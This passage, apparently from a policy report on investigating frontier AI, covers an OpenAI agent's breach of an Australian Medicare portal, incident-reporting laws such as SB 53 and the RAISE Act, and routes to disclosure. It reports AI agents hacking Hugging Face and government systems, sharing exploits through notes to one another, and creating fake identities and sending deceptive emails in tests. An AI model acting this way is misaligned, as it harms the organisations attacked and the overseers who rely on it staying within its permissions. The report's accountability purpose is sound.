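| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | At most, unexplained entries in server logs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | The same |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency | An email that nobody had read |
| 11 September | Staff found the email during a daily check | The email and first notes about it |
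| 15 September | Staff confirmed the vulnerability | Technical analysis |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | Messages between departments |
| 23 November | A minister tabled documents in parliament | The published documents, and perhaps more |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so even a well-placed source inside the company might not have known about it in July. After documenting the breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to email the agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government also caused some delay. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and was not read for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's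 office.

If someone had asked Services Australia in August whether an AI agent had breached its systems, the agency would probably have said no in good faith, because at best it had server logs that nobody had a reason to examine. The Hartford police, by contrast, had documents about Flock that a better search could have found.

Once the government knew about the breach, its records became very informative. A senator's request got them tabled within about two months of the public announcement, sooner than many freedom-of-information requests produce records. They show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

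They are less conclusive about what the agent took. OpenAI told the agency it had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information, but this was the company's account of its own review. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. An investigator could check OpenAI's account by requesting the agency's own analysis of its server logs.

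### What frontier AI laws keep confidential

A government can learn of such incidents sooner by requiring developers to report them. California and New York have passed laws that do this, but both laws exempt the reports from public records requests.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Internal use is the subject outsiders have the most trouble investigating.

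The law makes these documents, along with certain whistleblower reports, "exempt from the California Public Records Act". The legislature reasoned that releasing them could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". That justifies secrecy while a security flaw is unfixed, but the exemption has no time limit. The state also doesn't have to show that releasing a particular report would do harm, whereas a federal agency usually must under FOIA.

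New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The governor signed its final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The reporting provision, New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), exempts the reports from the state's records law, including any copies sent to other public bodies. Requesters therefore can't use that law to get the reports from another public body, as the Legal Aid Society did when it obtained redacted copies of New York police contracts from the city comptroller.

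The public will get yearly summaries containing "anonymized and aggregated information", not the reports themselves. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Few companies train models this large, so the states may have to leave out most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

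Both laws exempt particular documents, so requesters can still ask for others. SB 53 lets a large developer set its own reasonable schedule for the risk summaries if it tells the office in writing. That notice is not a risk summary, so a requester might get it. A requester could also reasonably ask how many incident reports the office has received and what procedure it uses to review them, though the office could claim other exemptions.

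The EU AI Act of 2024 also requires regulators to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain from developers. But the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

#### Incidents the California law misses

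SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Under most of the law's definition, a critical safety incident must involve someone being hurt or a disaster, such as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

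The law also failed to cover an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 53, calls this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack. The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

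Military use is another gap. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Outsiders still depend mostly on FOIA to learn about military deployments.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Illinois passed a similar one in mid-2026, but KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a draft bill from two House members would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. In return, it would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks under a federal standard.

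### Checking what companies promise to publish

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

A company can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full version for five years. The description resembles a Vaughn index, but SB 53 gives members of the public no right to ask a judge to review it.

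Outsiders can compare what a company publishes with what it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this with OpenAI's latest models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so.

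This kind of check is quick and cheap, and a missing document is much stronger evidence than an empty search of purchase data. If a document was due on release day and isn't on the company's website a week later, the company has probably missed its deadline. But it may still have done the assessment and kept the results private. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation.

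### Sources closer to the company

#### Incident reports

A company's own account of an incident can contain details that investigators would not get through any records request. At a security conference in August 2026, OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, according to Fortune. During the evaluation of an unreleased model, agents that had been struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

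No public body is likely to have held those messages. But the company decides what to include in such an account and when to give it. In the same week, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The published account did not name that company, so an investigator can't ask the victim for its version of events.

Outside experts whom a developer invites in can see more than other outsiders, but the developer usually decides what they may examine and publish.

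Government testers can also learn a lot about a model before most outsiders do. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The institute is a public body, so a requester could ask it for more information, though it could withhold details that would help an attacker.

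#### Court cases and securities filings

In a lawsuit, each side can use discovery to demand the other's internal documents, such as emails and test results, and to question its executives under oath. Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that in November 2026 four non-profits sued five developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, seeking to freeze frontier AI development. If a judge dismisses the case early, the plaintiffs may get no internal documents. Even if it proceeds, companies can usually mark much of what they hand over as confidential. The public then sees mainly what the parties file openly or use at trial, so the exhibits attached to each motion are worth checking.

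A company that sells shares to the public must also file reports disclosing its finances, main risks and important lawsuits, and investors can sue if it misleads them. These filings are useful for learning about revenue, spending and very large contracts, but they rarely describe how a particular model behaves. They also cover the whole company. Alphabet's filings, for example, cover Google's advertising business as well as its AI.

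#### Whistleblowers

Employees can answer almost any of the eight questions, but their legal protection is limited. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and from retaliating against them for doing so. These protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who comes across a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

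Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. The law also protects only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and does not mention journalists or watchdog groups. An investigator should never tell a source that SB 53 protects them, and should suggest the source talk to a lawyer before sharing anything.

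### Capacity and pressure

Few organisations can afford to use all these methods. Both The Intercept and the Legal Aid Society had to sue for the contracts they wanted. Frontier developers release new models far faster than agencies answer difficult requests, so by the time a contract is released, the customer may have moved to a different model.

Investigators benefit from sharing their work. The New York Times, for example, could draw on the Clearview records from MuckRock's requests. A group that publishes its documents and the wording of its requests saves the next investigator months. Groups can also divide the work by skill, as Human Rights Watch and Cure53 did with the Xinjiang police app.

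Companies can make an investigation expensive even when they lose in court, as Palantir mostly did against Republik. In US lawsuits, a company can also subpoena documents from organisations that are not part of the case. Even when the subpoena is justified, a small group has to pay a lawyer to answer it. Keeping sources' names out of ordinary email and finding a lawyer before starting work are therefore sensible precautions.

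### Proposals for more disclosure

#### Publishing the review rules

The proposal with the broadest support is to publish the White House's framework for reviewing new models. The 28 signatories of the September letter to the president asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

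Their main argument is that early access gives the government power over which models the public can use, so the public should know the rules. They also argue that secrecy favours the largest companies. A company that has not seen the rules can't prepare for a review, and Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions.

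The supporters disagree about what should come next. People can want to see the rules because they think them too strict or too weak. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which signed the letter, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants more formal oversight and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put that oversight under a civilian-led federal framework.

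The best objection to publishing the rules is that they would tell hostile governments and criminals what the reviewers check and what they miss. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* answers that the government could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. That answer is convincing for most of the framework, but less so for the exact thresholds, because a developer that knew them could design a model to fall just below them.

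The coalition accepts in its letter that there may be "legitimate reasons" to withhold some portions, contrary to The Next Web's further claim that it ignores the security argument.

#### Publishing contracts

Governments could also publish redacted AI contracts when they sign them, so that nobody has to sue to see the basic terms. The releases to The Intercept suggest that the Pentagon could have published much of the contract text earlier. Companies would object that rivals could study their prices and technical plans, though redactions could protect the plans.

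A published contract would be more useful if the government also disclosed the underlying models, the total it paid each year, and the results of any evaluation.

#### Wider incident reporting

Calls to strengthen safety laws increased after the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. OpenAI and Wiener want SB 53 to cover more, and the Australian government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

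Wider reporting would tell governments more, but the public would learn little if every report stayed exempt from records laws. Companies may be franker in confidential reports, and publishing a report too early could expose a flaw that someone else can still exploit. A time limit on the exemption would address the second concern. For example, the state could release a report six months after the company fixed the problem, with technical details and personal information removed.

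Candour is harder to protect, because companies that expect publication may describe incidents as vaguely as the law allows. Penalties for misleading reports would help, but officials would need some way to check the reports, such as the power to inspect a developer's logs.
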